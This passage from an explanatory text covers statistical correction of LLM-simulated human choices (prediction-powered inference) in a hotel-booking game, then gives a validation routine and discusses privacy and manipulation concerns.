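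Suppose 100 people each make one choice, and 50 go to the hotel. The simulation predicts that 60 will go in the same 100 cases, and it matches the person's choice in 80 of them. It also predicts a rate of 60 percent over an unlimited number of further cases. In the 100 shared cases, the human rate minus the simulated rate is −10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 percent.

This equals the human average because the simulation's average is the same for the matched cases and the further cases. If its average for the further cases had been 63 percent, the corrected estimate would be 53 percent, because the difference would be a sign that the 100 matched cases happened to include slightly unappealing hotels.

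Using the simulation makes the estimate more precise. With half of people going, the variance of a single choice is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The gap between the human and simulated choice is −1 in 15 cases, +1 in 5 and 0 in 80, so its variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The unlimited simulated data add no sampling error. The 100 people therefore give an estimate as precise as one from 100 × 0.25/0.19, or about 132, people without a simulation.

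A weight, λ, can improve on this by controlling how much the simulation counts:

corrected average = human average + λ × (simulated average on all cases − simulated average on matched cases)

With λ = 1, this formula is the same as the first, and with λ = 0, it doesn't use the simulation. The best λ is the covariance of the human and simulated choices divided by the variance of the simulated ones. The human and simulated choices are both "go" in 45 of the 100 cases, so the covariance is 0.45 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.15. The variance of the simulated choices is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which gives λ = 0.625.

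*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of people needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in human choices that the predictions explain. Here R² = 0.15²/(0.25 × 0.24) = 0.375, so the 100 people with predictions give as much precision as 100/(1 − 0.375) = 160 people without them. The margin of error shrinks from 9.8 points to 7.7.

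The same calculation for other levels of agreement, with the booking rates unchanged, shows why the weight matters:

| Agreement | 100 people are worth, with λ = 1 | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86 | 120 |
| 80% | 132 | 160 |
| 90% | 278 | 300 |

At 70 percent agreement, the unweighted correction is worse than ignoring the simulation.

These figures are slightly optimistic because the researcher estimates λ from the same small sample, and the rule becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 people. The matched cases must also come from the same population as the further cases. In the hotel game, one person's ten choices aren't independent observations, so the standard formulas would overstate the precision of estimates from full games.

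Gains in practice have been much smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas in which adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), the best language-model predictions increased the effective sample size for estimating averages by 2.6 percent in one large American survey and 2.8 percent in another. A predictor that learned from historical data increased it by 12.2 percent in the first survey. Hullman and colleagues also note that a researcher with enough human data to estimate the simulation's errors may already have enough to answer the question.

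#### Correcting an effect takes people in both conditions

In the example with two experts, the simulation's prediction was 10 points too low for Greedy and 10 points too high for Honest. If the researcher has human data for both groups, the corrected predictions are 60 percent for Greedy and 50 percent for Honest, and the effect has the right sign. If the researcher has human data only for Greedy and adds the same 10 points to both predictions, Greedy's rises from 50 to the correct 60 percent, but Honest's rises from 60 to 70. The estimated effect is still a 10-point rise from Greedy to Honest, and the prediction for Honest is now 20 points too high instead of 10.

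### A validation routine

For a new study with simulated hotel customers, a researcher could work through these steps:

1. Fix the prompts, models and rules for excluding data before seeing the human results, and write down the predicted effect, not just the predicted choices. Otherwise, a researcher who tries twenty prompts can report the one that happened to match.
2. Vary the wording. Horton and colleagues translated their snow-shovel question into ten languages, had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions, and asked it for ten more designed to change the answers. The political pattern survived the rewriting, but in translation "liberal" participants came out to the right of "moderate" ones. People should answer some of the new versions too.
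3. Compare the simulation with something simple. For single choices in the hotel game, this could be the customer with no memory, which beat the full simulation against Honest. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a model by how much human data a conventional algorithm would need to predict equally well. If the answer is 30 people, it may be easier to recruit 30 people. For effects, the comparison should include a forecast of no change and the guesses of ordinary people.
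4. Hold out a human condition. A researcher could remove every game against Honest from the hotel data, predict how bookings change between Greedy and Honest, and only then look at the removed games. New hotels and new players would also guard against memorization.
5. Report the spread as well as the average. In about half of the combinations of price and political view in the snow-shovel simulation, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. For repeated games, the report should also include how many customers always book, never book, or stop after a lie.
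6. Record the exact model version, the settings and the raw replies, and repeat the human comparison after changing models. The GPT-3 models in Horton and colleagues' first draft are no longer in service, so they reran their experiments on newer ones and published the code.

### Privacy and manipulation

Shapira and colleagues see an ethical advantage in simulated customers, because researchers who collect less human data have less private information to protect. The advantage shrinks as simulations use more personal data. Anthis and colleagues suggest making simulated people more accurate by giving the model the participant's emails, messages and social media posts, with the participant's agreement. This material reveals far more than a record of hotel choices, and it can contain information about people who never agreed to take part.

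Shapira and colleagues also warn that people could use better choice prediction maliciously, and they call for clear ethical guidelines. A booking site could use a predictor to find and hide reviews that lead customers to bad hotels. But a seller could use the same predictor to pick the review most likely to sell a bad hotel. Raifer and colleagues' planning expert already chose its reviews in a similar way. Removing names from the training data wouldn't stop the seller, who only needs to know how customers in general respond.
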